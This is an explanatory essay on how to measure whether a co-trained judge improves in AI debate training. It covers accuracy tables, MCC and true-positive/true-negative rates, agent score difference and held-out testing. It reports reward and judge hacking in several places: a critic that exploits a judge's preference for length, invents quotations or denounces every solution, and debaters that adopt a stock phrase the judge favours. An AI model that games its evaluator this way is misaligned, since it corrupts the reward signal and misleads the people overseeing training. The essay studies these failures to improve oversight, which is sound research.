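# Measuring whether a judge improves when it trains alongside the debaters

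## Why a rising accuracy curve proves little when the judge is also training

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily answer. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker but trusted model, reads the arguments and picks a side. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent looking for flaws, so a judge who could not have answered alone will still tend to pick correctly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) places debate under scalable oversight, the search for forms of supervision that keep working as tasks get harder.

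In debate training, the judge's verdict is also the debaters' reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely, so it pushes the debaters towards whatever wins. The method is attractive because it can run without anyone knowing the right answer. To find out whether it works, researchers run it on questions whose answers they do know and plot judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the verdict matches the known answer. If the judge was training alongside the debaters, a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80% over a run is very little evidence on its own that the judge got better at judging, although it may have improved.

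### Frozen judges and co-trained judges

In most recent debate training, only the debaters learn. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the reward), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on hard mathematics problems. The model writes a solution as "Alice" and criticises it as "Bob". A smaller Gemini model, the judge, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The judge is frozen, meaning its weights don't change during training.

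Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by A. Radhakrishnan, describes the other arrangement. The models are old, all of them started from Claude 2, but the design is unusually easy to follow. The questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test on long passages, and are reduced to two possible answers each. The debaters can read the passage, but the judge cannot. Each debater writes one argument for its assigned answer without seeing the opposing argument. The judge then gives each answer a logit, the raw score that a language model converts into a probability. A debater's reward is the logit of its own answer minus the logit of the other.

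The setup so far would be the same with a frozen judge, but this judge was also trained. On a random fraction of the debates, the training program paired the judge's input with the correct answer and adjusted the judge's weights to predict that answer. The debaters' reward depended only on the judge's verdicts, not on the correct answers. A judge trained this way during the debaters' run is called a co-trained judge.

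The reason to train the judge is that a frozen one gives the debaters a fixed target. As they train, they begin to write arguments unlike those on which the judge was reliable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this problem as a main cause of models gaming their reward, and it proposes updating the evaluator together with the model. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking, or winning verdicts through the judge's errors, unless someone restricts the players. They had to cap the critic's word count to prevent it.

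The other reason to train the judge is that an off-the-shelf model may never have learned to read a debate in which one side benefits from misleading it. Researchers at Anthropic hoped that a judge reading debates would eventually match a model that reads the passage itself, but thought this unlikely unless the judge was trained. Their longer-term plan, drafted with New York University, also depends on training the judge because it sets no fixed rules of argument. Norms of debate are supposed to emerge as the debaters learn what convinces the judge and the judge learns which habits of argument go with correct answers.

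Some evidence from outside debate supports the idea that a judge improves when it trains alongside the models it judges. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a small verifier model that is retrained over several rounds on solutions from a "sneaky" prover, a model that tries to get wrong answers accepted. With each round, a sneaky prover needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions. *Cooper* (2025) reports that training a reward model together with the model it scores counters reward hacking.

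Not everyone is persuaded that co-training helps. Kenton and colleagues expect debate with a fixed judge to scale better than updating a reward model online, because in debate the strong model itself helps the judge. The survey itself warns that adaptation is not enough if both sides merely settle into better-hidden reward hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists judge exploitation as an open problem. Whether co-training helps is therefore an empirical question, and the obvious evidence to check is the accuracy curve.

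### Accuracy shows only a difference

The trouble with the curve fits in one line:

accuracy = σ(s − m), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here s is the judge's skill at reaching the right verdict, m is the debaters' power to mislead, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When s − m is 0, the probability is 50%, which is chance when there are two answers. When s − m is 1.1, the odds are about three to one, or 75%. If m is negative, the arguments help the judge more than they hurt. Elo ratings in chess use the same form to turn a difference between two ratings into a winning probability.

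If a run starts with judge skill at 1.1 and debater power at 0, accuracy is 75%. If training then raises both by 1, the difference is still 1.1, so the accuracy curve stays flat at 75%, even though the judge has improved enough to score 89% against the original debaters. If the debaters had gained 1.5 while the judge gained 1, accuracy would have dropped to 65%, and someone watching the curve might have stopped the run, thinking the judge was getting worse.

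Rising curves are no easier. Suppose accuracy goes from 75% to 80%, which means that the difference grew from 1.1 to about 1.39. All of these histories fit:

| Change in judge skill | Change in debaters' power to mislead | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| +0.29 | 0 | 80% |
| 0 | −0.29 | 80% |
| +1.29 | +1.00 | 80% |
| −0.71 | −1.00 | 80% |

In the last row the judge has become considerably worse. The debaters have simply stopped misleading it even faster.

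Each accuracy figure is one equation in two unknowns, one for the judge and one for the debaters, so ten checkpoints (saved copies of the models at points in training) give ten equations in twenty unknowns. Testing on ten thousand questions instead of five hundred makes each figure more precise but doesn't reduce the number of unknowns. Separating the judge's effect from the debaters' requires holding one fixed while the other varies.

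The difficulty of the judge's test changes whenever the debaters' weights do, because the judge is tested on a question plus a debate that the debaters write. Accuracy is measured against the correct answer to a reading question, which stays the same, whereas a win rate compares two players that are both changing. But with known answers we can tell only whether a verdict was right, not how hard it was to get right.

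Kenton and colleagues had a similar problem interpreting a flat win rate between their two debaters. Alice's win rate against Bob can stay flat because both have stopped learning or because their gains cancel out. To find out which, the researchers had to match each player against slightly earlier and later copies of its opponent. Bob had improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40%.

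### What can lift the curve

Accuracy may rise because the judge's skill s has increased, which is the explanation people hope for. In that case, the judge has learned something that would help it judge many debaters, including ones it has never encountered, such as how to check whether a quotation supports the claim built on it or notice which objection went unanswered.

A judge's accuracy may rise because the debaters have changed, even if the judge has not improved. Runs with a frozen judge show that training the debaters alone can change the judge's results. In the comparison runs of Kenton and colleagues, where the debater Alice argued to the judge without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Arnesen and colleagues, by contrast, found that training debaters to win made the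 judge more accurate. Debaters might find better evidence for true answers, or stop using misleading tactics that don't work. When Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, the model soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problem, apparently because that was the easier way to win.

When one debater proposes the answer, the judge's accuracy can rise just because the proposed answers get better. In the debate runs, Alice's solutions to held-out problems were correct somewhat under 67% of the time at the start and about 75% at the peak. A judge that accepted every solution unread would have gained about eight points of accuracy over that period without ever being able to tell good solutions from bad.

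A judge can also become fitted to the particular debaters it trains with. In the DeepMind runs, the critic, Bob, learned different habits with different judges. With the standard judge, he learned to nitpick the wording of problems, for instance whether a question meant real or complex numbers. With a deliberately weakened judge, he learned to bluff by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. A judge co-trained against the nitpicking Bob could learn to disregard complaints about wording, and its accuracy curve would rise. But that rule would not help against the Bob that invents quotations, and it would do harm against an honest critic who has found a real ambiguity. This report uses "tracking" to mean gains that hold against the current debaters but do not carry over to others.

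Finally, the judge may have learned the questions. A co-trained judge sees the correct answers during training, and if the test reuses those questions it can score well by remembering them, whatever the debaters write. Anthropic checked for this in a neat way. The researchers trained a second, "blind" judge on the same 1,586 questions and answers but never showed it any arguments. On 500 questions kept out of training, here is how the two compared:

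| Training step | Judge that reads the debate | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge learned nothing that transferred to unseen questions, which the update attributes to memorisation. Its accuracy starts well above 50% because the answer choices alone contain clues to the correct answer. The debate-reading judge gained 4.6 points on the same questions, so its gain cannot come from memorised answers. If the test had used the training questions, both judges' accuracy might have risen, and the comparison would have been much harder to interpret.

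Testing on unseen questions does much less to rule out the possibility that the judge has fitted to its debater. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training data to a fifth, they found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to do mathematics. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are specific to the problem. Similarly, a judge's trick for coping with one debater will probably work on new questions, as long as the same debater is arguing them.

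These explanations are not exclusive, and a real run could easily contain all of them at once in different amounts.

### The accuracy table

Each accuracy figure depends on both the judge and the debater, so it should be recorded for that pair. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines α(D, J) as the accuracy of judge J when it reads debates between two identical copies of debater D. Applying this definition to the checkpoints of a training run gives a grid with judges as rows and debaters as columns, where A(i, j) is the accuracy of judge checkpoint i on debates by debater checkpoint j.

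Here is the table for an invented run that obeys the one-line model, in which judge and debaters both gain 0.5 between checkpoints:

| | Debaters, start (m = 0) | Debaters, middle (m = 0.5) | Debaters, end (m = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge, start (s = 1.1)** | 75% | 65% | 52% |
| **Judge, middle (s = 1.6)** | 83% | 75% | 65% |
| **Judge, end (s = 2.1)** | 89% | 83% | 75% |

The usual accuracy curve pairs the judge with the debaters from the same point in training. It plots the diagonal cells A(1,1), A(2,2) and A(3,3), which are all 75%. This misses two changes that appear in the rest of the table. Down each column, the judge improves against fixed debaters, and along each row, the debaters become more misleading to a fixed judge.

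Now suppose that the judge was only tracking. Its general skill stays at 1.1 and at each checkpoint it has picked up just enough special knowledge of its current opponents to cancel their gains. The one-line model needs another term for this:

A(i, j) = σ(s_i − m_j + f_ij)

The added f_ij stands for how well judge i fits debater j in particular, over and above its general skill. In this run f is 0 everywhere except on the diagonal, where it equals m. The diagonal is 75%, 75%, 75% again. But the first column is also 75% from top to bottom, so the final judge does no better against the original debaters than the untrained judge did, and against the middle debaters it scores 65%, the same as the untrained judge. Two runs with the same curve can therefore have produced very different judges. (A real f would spread to neighbouring checkpoints and not sit so tidily on the diagonal, and so telling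 the two cases apart in practice takes more care.)

Anthropic's figures are better evidence than a diagonal. The update describes them as averages over all the debaters tested, sorted by judge checkpoint, so each is closer to the average of a row. If each judge faced the same mix of debaters, changes in the debaters can't explain the rise from 73.1% to 77.7%. But the judge may have adapted to these particular debaters, which all started from Claude 2, learned under the same kind of reward, and came from within the project. With 500 questions, each figure also has a standard error of nearly two points, so the size of the gain is rather uncertain.

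This distinction matters for Radhakrishnan's proposed next step, which was to co-train a judge on tasks with known answers, then freeze it while the debaters continued training on a new task. A judge with general skill might still judge well after that, but one that had been tracking the debaters could no longer adapt as they changed.

### The Red Queen

Biologists and evolutionary computing researchers met this problem decades before anyone trained a language model to debate. In 1973 Van Valen observed that a population whose competitors are evolving has to keep adapting just to maintain its fitness. He named the effect after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved simulated predator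 and prey robots against each other and explained why fitness is an ambiguous measure of progress in this setting. If fitness is constant, both populations may be stagnating or both may be improving. If one population's fitness rises, it may have improved or its opponents may have got worse.

They also separate three kinds of progress. Local progress is measured against current competitors, historical progress against past ones, and global progress against all possible ones, including new ones. Local progress does not guarantee the other two. Populations often drop a strategy when opponents find an answer to it and rediscover it once the opponents have moved on, so both sides keep adapting without improving overall. A co-trained judge could, for example, lose and regain its suspicion of long arguments in the same way.

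The accuracy table comes from this field too. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* (2004), Bader-Natal and Pollack credit Cliff and Miller with introducing it as the generation table, with one population's generations as rows and the other's as columns. They note that the familiar graph of fitness over time is the table's diagonal, and that two entries can be compared only if they share a row or column.

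The direction of the effect is harder to predict in debate than with predators and prey, where prey do worse when predators get better. Debaters compete with each other, not with the judge, and a more skilful pair might make the truth harder or easier for the judge to see. Anthropic's researchers plotted judge accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings, hoping to see it rise as the debaters grew stronger, and found no strong effect either way.

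## Choosing the quantity to track

Researchers plot several quantities during debate training, including judge accuracy and the debaters' Elo ratings. Each measures something different, and in practice some have risen while others fell. In the table, a "proposal" is a debater's own answer to the question, like Alice's solutions in the DeepMind runs.

| Quantity | Definition | Needs known answers? |
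|---|---|---|
| Reward or win rate | Share of the judge's votes or verdicts that go to a debater | No |
| Debater rating | Strength of a debater, fitted to its win rates against other debaters | No |
| Judge accuracy | Share of verdicts that match the known answer | Yes |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | Share of correct proposals that the judge accepts | Yes |
| True-negative rate (TNR) | Share of wrong proposals that the judge rejects | Yes |
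| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | Correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth | Yes |
| Proposal accuracy | Share of proposals that are correct, whatever the judge decides | Yes |
| Agent score difference | How much more a judge believes a model that argues for the true answer than one that argues for a false answer | Yes |

### Reward, win rate and rating

Reward is the easiest quantity to track, because the training program computes it anyway, but it can include terms unrelated to persuasion. In the runs of Kenton and colleagues, a critic that exceeds its word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess, and a player that formats its hidden reasoning wrongly gets −1 whatever the judge decides. Apart from such penalties, Alice's and Bob's rewards add up to one, so their average is a half however the game changes. Win rate has a similar problem in self-play, because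 a model that debates a copy of itself, with the sides swapped halfway, wins half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got round this with a tournament. They took four language models and made stronger and weaker debaters out of them, mostly by having a model write several arguments and keeping the one that a second model found most persuasive. That gave 20 debaters. Pairs of them argued opposite answers to QuALITY questions in front of a GPT-4-Turbo judge and then swapped answers, because some answers are easier to defend than others. From the 80 resulting win rates the researchers fitted a rating E for each debater, so that as nearly as possible

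win rate of debater 1 against debater 2 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Calculating the ratings doesn't require knowing which answer is correct.

Khan and colleagues then used the known answers to check whether the judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. They had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions and found that it was, an effect that Anthropic's researchers had looked for and not found. Models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. In consultancy, where a single model argues to the judge with no opponent, the judge was less accurate the more often the consultants won. So a rising rating can go with better or worse verdicts, and finding out which requires known answers.

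Debater ratings also depend on the judge, which makes them hard to interpret when the judge is training too. When Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same matches, the ratings differed, and stronger judges spread the debaters further apart. So if the best debater's lead grows from 100 points to 200 over a run, the judge's improvement may account for all of the increase.

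### Judge accuracy and the share of correct proposals

Judge accuracy does use the known answers, but better proposals can lift it on their own, by an amount that depends on the judge's two rates. If p is proposal accuracy, then

judge accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct proposals and rejects 60% of wrong ones. Here is how it does on 1,000 debates, first when half the proposals are correct and then after the proposer has improved and 95% are correct.

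| | 50% of proposals correct | 95% of proposals correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, judge accepts (TP) | 450 | 855 |
| Correct, judge rejects (FN) | 50 | 95 |
| Wrong, judge rejects (TN) | 300 | 30 |
| Wrong, judge accepts (FP) | 200 | 20 |
| Judge accuracy | 75% | 88.5% |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.33 |

Accuracy has gone up by 13.5 points even though the judge has not changed, because it now sees mostly correct proposals, which it was always good at judging.

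The MCC in the last row is the measure that Kenton and colleagues chose for their judge. Its formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient is +1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 for one that is always wrong. It also depends on how far a given verdict can be trusted, which changes with the share of proposals that are correct. When half the proposals are correct, 50 of the judge's 350 rejections are mistakes, but when 95% are correct, 95 of its 125 rejections are mistakes, so a rejection is a much weaker sign that the proposal is wrong. The coefficient therefore falls from 0.52 to 0.33, which could be mistaken for a serious decline in the judge.

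Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, write the same quantity in a form that separates the two influences:

MCC = √(p(1 − p) / (b(1 − b))) × (TPR + TNR − 1)

Here b is the share of proposals that the judge accepts. The bracket on the right depends only on the judge's two rates and is 0.5 in both columns. The whole fall comes from the square root, which depends on the mix of proposals.

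Kenton and colleagues picked MCC partly because class imbalance, an unequal mix of correct and wrong proposals, affects it less than it affects accuracy. This is usually true, but imbalance still affects MCC. In *Mind your prevalence!* (2024), Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, who work on predicting the properties of chemicals, constructed a case in which both of a classifier's rates are worse on a second test set, yet its accuracy and MCC are higher because that set has a different share of positives.

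How much this matters depends on how much the proposer's accuracy changes. Alice's rise from about 67% to 75% would lower the example judge's MCC only from 0.53 to 0.52, so a large fall in MCC in such a run must come from the judge's own rates. On an easier dataset, where training could take the proposer from 50% to 95%, the same fall might occur with no change in the judge's rates.

The simplest remedy is to report the two rates separately, with proposal accuracy beside them. Anyone can compute the other figures from these three. Chicco and colleagues, who prefer MCC to other single-number summaries, themselves write that TPR and TNR "describe the classifier completely". Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the average of the two rates when a single number is unavoidable. It is equivalent to Youden's J, the bracket in the formula above:

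J = TPR + TNR − 1 = TPR − FPR

where FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong proposals that the judge accepts. The example judge has balanced accuracy of 75% and J of 0.5 in both columns.

Even so, balanced accuracy hides the direction of the judge's errors. A judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 60% has the same balanced accuracy as one with a TPR of 60% and a TNR of 90%, but training against them is very different. The first judge rewards the proposer for 40% of its wrong answers, while the second withholds reward for 40% of its correct ones.

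Reporting TNR requires more test questions as the proposer gets better. With 1,000 debates and half the proposals wrong, the standard error of a 60% TNR is about two points. When only 50 proposals are wrong, it is about seven points, and most changes between checkpoints will be too small to distinguish from noise.

Two-choice debates with assigned sides, like those on QuALITY, avoid the problem because every debate contains one correct answer and one wrong one, so the share of correct answers can't drift. Collot and colleagues consider plain accuracy suitable for such pairwise judgements. The order in which the judge reads the debaters still needs balancing, and Khan and colleagues did this by having each transcript judged twice, once in each order. However, these debates can't be used to measure proposal accuracy, because the debaters don't choose what to argue.

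### What a reward curve contains

Seen through the two rates, reward becomes more useful. The share of proposals that the judge accepts, which is Alice's average reward apart from penalties, is

b = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Collot and colleagues show for judges in general that if the judge's rates stay fixed, reward changes by J times the change in proposal accuracy. In the example, raising proposal accuracy by 45 points raises the acceptance rate by 22.5 points, from 65% to 87.5%. If the judge is better than chance and reward rises while proposal accuracy falls, the judge's rates must have changed.

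Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of proposal accuracy from the judge's verdicts, p = (b − FPR) / J. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind because the raw share of accepted answers is biased. In a training run, it works only if the judge's rates are measured again at each checkpoint. Suppose the example judge accepted 40% of wrong proposals when it was measured at the start, but by a later checkpoint the debaters have learned to get 60% past it. If half the proposals are correct, the judge accepts 75% of them, and the old rates give an estimate of 70% correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses the reuse of one set of rates for several models and finds that sensitivity to the mismatch scales with 1/J, so it is worst for weak judges.

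### Agent score difference

Judge accuracy also depends on which answers the models choose to argue for. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time when allowed to pick a side on grade-school mathematics problems. A judge under OpenTrust would therefore be over 90% accurate on these problems while providing no oversight.

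Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares how well the same model does when it argues for the truth and when it argues for a falsehood:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for it in a separate run. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1 and the difference is 0, as it should be. The two probabilities need not add up to one, since they come from separate conversations, except in a debate where identical debaters write simultaneously. The judge then reads the same transcript either way, and the measure reduces to a form of judge accuracy.

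In practice, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replace the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinities, which simplifies the formula to 2 × (p_true − p_false). For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the average of p_true − p_false is TPR − FPR. The average score is therefore twice Youden's J, so it again doesn't depend on how often the model is right.

In their small test, with 100 questions and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 out of a possible 2. A judge that answered alone scored 1.24, and consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37. The measure needs a model that will argue convincingly for a false answer on request. It is reasonable to assume that an untrained model will do this, but a model in the middle of debate training may come to ignore the request, as Alice did.

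### Reward rises while the judge and the proposals get worse

Two studies from 2026 show the measures parting ways in actual training. Both used frozen judges.

Kenton and colleagues trained a debater model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and randomly assigned half to training and half to validation. The judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The debater model started slightly below that but soon passed it, after which the judge was the weaker model.

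One version of the training rewarded Alice for matching the known answer, as a ceiling on what the judge-based methods could reach. In the comparison runs without a critic, called "single-player", reward kept climbing while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Proposal accuracy rose at first and then declined. Tracking reward alone would therefore have given the false impression that training was going well.

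The three curves together also indicate which of the judge's acceptance rates got worse. If reward rises while fewer proposals are correct, the judge must be accepting a larger share of the correct proposals, the wrong ones, or both. If it were accepting a larger share of only the correct ones, J would have risen. But MCC fell, and the mix of proposals changed too little to explain the drop, so the judge was almost certainly accepting a larger share of the wrong ones.

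In the debate runs MCC stayed stable for much longer and proposal accuracy held near its peak. The peaks on validation problems were these:

| Training method | Peak proposal accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single-player, judge's verdict as reward | 72.6% |
| Debate, judge's verdict as reward | 74.7% |
| Known answers as reward (ceiling) | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between single-player training and the ceiling. The gain is small, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the gain lasts. On a task without known answers, nobody can tell when performance peaks, so a method that stays at its peak is more useful than one whose training must be stopped at the right moment.

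The two-point difference is somewhat uncertain because it rests on three single-player runs and four debate runs, with only one run for the ceiling. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used the same validation answers to find each run's peak and to score it, which probably inflates all three figures a little. The separation of the curves later in training doesn't depend on any of this.

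It depends on limiting the length of Bob's critiques, which the debate runs capped at 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won nearly every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Proposal accuracy fell sharply, as Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post about the work. However, 150 words may not be enough for a critic to explain a subtle error.

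### Proposals improve while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which used a similar set-up but produced different curves. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and the judge in the main comparison was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. One debater proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem and the other criticised it. In a longer version, the proposer could reply and the critic then spoke last.

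Proposal accuracy on held-out problems rose throughout training, and debate did better than consultancy with the weak judge, but the judge itself got worse. In the longer version, its accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in strong language, and sometimes to agree with the proposer at first and then oppose it in the final message. The same trend appeared more slowly with a judge as capable as the debaters.

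The comparison between debate and consultancy is weak evidence, because the published curves come from a single random seed and Wells and colleagues put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task was also too easy. The debater model could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). The evidence that the judge got worse is stronger, because the researchers could read the critic's tactics in the transcripts.

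### Whether a declining judge matters

Wells and colleagues suggest that a judge that gets worse may be acceptable if only the quality of proposals matters. Kenton and colleagues make a similar argument about the critic, Bob. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a motivated defence lawyer whose job is to attack the solution as hard as he can, and accept that he may lie as long as Alice's answers are correct.

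Reinforcement learning favours answers that earn more reward than the alternatives, so the proposer's learning depends on the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers, which on average is J. A judge that accepts 30% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones would look poor on an accuracy plot, but a correct answer would still earn three times as much reward on average as a wrong one. This may be why proposals kept improving in the Wells runs. Similarly, in the DeepMind study, the researchers weakened the judge and instructed Bob to mislead it. Bob invented errors and the judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

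However, J can keep shrinking. When Bob wins nearly every debate, as he did without a word limit, correct and wrong answers earn almost the same reward, and the proposer has little to learn from. In the single-player runs, the judge was too gullible instead, and Alice earned reward for wrong answers. This is worse because she could then raise her score by getting better at giving wrong answers. MCC or accuracy would fall in both cases. Only the separate rates show whether the judge has become too harsh or too gullible.

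Both studies could measure proposal accuracy because their problems had known answers, but debate is meant for tasks without them. In real use, a fall in the judge's rates on a separate set of solved problems may be the only warning. Kenton and colleagues think Bob's capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws look like judge hacking, and they list this among the main limitations of their work.

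There is even less reason to tolerate decline in a co-trained judge. Discarding the debate after training makes sense if Alice's answers are all anyone wants from the run. But Radhakrishnan proposed using the trained judge on a new task, and a judge that rejects most correct answers would be useless for that, even if its training run produced good proposals.

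## Testing the judge on questions with known answers

The most direct way to measure a co-trained judge is to have it judge debates on questions whose answers the researchers know and the judge has never seen, and to repeat this as training goes on. The steps are these:

1. Check the known answers. Then, before training starts, divide the questions into three sets: one for training the judge, one for choosing between checkpoints and settings, and one for the final test.
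2. At each checkpoint, have the current debaters argue the questions in the second set afresh.
3. Have the judge from that checkpoint read these debates and give its verdicts, with its own training switched off.
4. Score the verdicts, and save every transcript and every verdict along with the average.
5. Once the checkpoint is chosen, open the third set. Run the starting checkpoint and the chosen one on it, once, on the same questions.

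The first step, which is easy to neglect, is to check that the supplied answers are correct. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report dropping three collections of coding and mathematics problems because too many of the supplied answers were wrong. If a share e of the answers is wrong at random, the measured gain on a two-way verdict is the real gain multiplied by 1 − 2e, so with 10% wrong answers a real gain of 5 points is measured as 4. A co-trained judge also learns from the wrong answers.

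The debates in the second step have to be new because the judge will face the current debaters. The transcripts are still worth saving, since judging takes much less compute than debating. Elasky and colleagues later swapped in a stronger judge and re-ran only the final verdict on each stored debate.

Switching off training during tests matters in a program like Anthropic's, which trained the judge on a random fraction of all debates. If test debates go through the same training loop, some of them become training data. Human judges can't stop learning, because they remember earlier debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each participant therefore judged only one debate, which prevents carryover from earlier debates but requires many participants.

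### New questions, new passages, new subjects

"Held out" can mean several things, and each rules out a different explanation of a high score.

| What is new in the test | What this rules out | What could still lift the score |
|---|---|---|
| The debates, on training questions | Remembered transcripts | Remembered answers |
| The questions | Remembered answers | Facts about passages that training questions share |
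| The passages or source documents | Facts about those passages | Cues typical of the collection, such as how its authors write wrong options |
| The subject area or type of task | Cues typical of the collection | Habits of the debaters |

Most debate experiments ensure only that the test questions are new. Kenton and colleagues split one collection of mathematics problems at random into two halves, and Anthropic drew its 500 test questions at random from QuALITY. But QuALITY asks several questions about each passage, so a random draw can put questions about the same story in both the training and test sets. The judge reads only quotations from the passages, but after several debates about one story it may know enough of the plot to answer another question about it. Dividing the questions by passage prevents this and takes no extra work.

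The test questions must also be new to the debaters. Although the debaters' reward doesn't use the known answers, a debater that has argued a question hundreds of times will argue it differently from how it would argue a new one.

The same difference can spoil the judge's training data. In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide whether online videos are scams after reading a debate between a "prosecution" and a "defence". They split their 5,290 training videos in half and trained one debater on each half. Each debater then wrote the debates for the half it had not seen, so the judge learned from debates like those in the test, where the videos were also new to the debater. Statisticians call this cross-fitting. It required training two debaters in addition to the one used in the test, which was trained on all 5,290 videos. A co-training run could avoid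 the extra debaters by rewarding its debaters on one half of the training questions and training the judge on debates about the other half.

A new subject area is a much harder test for the judge. Neither Anthropic nor Kenton and colleagues ran such a test, although Radhakrishnan proposed testing a frozen judge on a new task.

### Anthropic's experiment of 2023

In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models tended to ignore their opponents and lose coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore used a single-argument format for this experiment, asking each debater only for an opening statement that answered the most obvious objections in advance.

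QuALITY normally offers four answers to each question. The two-choice version kept the correct answer and the wrong one that looked most plausible. The debaters put their quotations from the passage between tags, and a program checked each one and labelled it verified or unverified. The judge could not see the passage and was told to trust only verified quotations. Debaters could quote as much as they liked. A debater that pasted in the whole passage would have turned the task into an ordinary reading test, so the researchers watched for this. The amount of quotation stayed roughly constant.

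Before training anything, the team checked that a debater could become more persuasive. Like Khan and colleagues, they kept the most convincing of several arguments, and they found that the debater's rating rose with the number of arguments to choose from. They then trained the debaters by reinforcement learning. In early runs, when the judge was not yet training, the debaters learned a stock opening for wrong answers that the judge favored, conceding that "at first glance" the other choice might appear correct.

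In the full experiment the judge also trained, as did the blind judge, which saw the same questions without the arguments. To measure accuracy, each debater argued against a copy of itself, so neither side was stronger. Over 50 training steps, the judge that read the debates rose from 73.1% to 77.7% on the 500 held-out questions, while the blind judge stayed near 67%. The gap between them grew from 5.9 points at the start to 8.7 at step 25 and 10.7 at step 50.

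The team also tested the judges on debates between unequally skilled debaters. Accuracy fell a good deal when the stronger debater was defending the wrong answer, but it fell notably less for the step-50 judge than for the earlier ones.

### What a blind judge can and cannot rule out

The blind judge controls for more than memorised answers. Wrong options in a test often have something in common, such as being shorter or more extreme, and a judge trained on 1,586 answered questions could learn to spot it. Testing on held-out questions wouldn't reveal this, because the skill would work on them too. But the blind judge had the same chance to learn it, and its accuracy was the same after training as before.

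Comparison with the blind judge won't show whether the other judge has learned shallow cues from the arguments. For example, a judge that trains on correct answers could easily learn that an argument beginning "at first glance" belongs to the wrong side. Its accuracy on held-out questions would rise while the blind judge's would not, but the gain would disappear once the debaters dropped the phrase. Radhakrishnan reports that training the judge in parallel made the phrase "a nonissue", which fits a judge that learned to see through it and debaters that gave it up when it stopped working. An easy way to check for such cues is to have another model paraphrase the arguments before the judge reads them. A judge that relies on wording will lose accuracy, although a clumsy paraphrase will also somewhat reduce the accuracy of a judge that doesn't.

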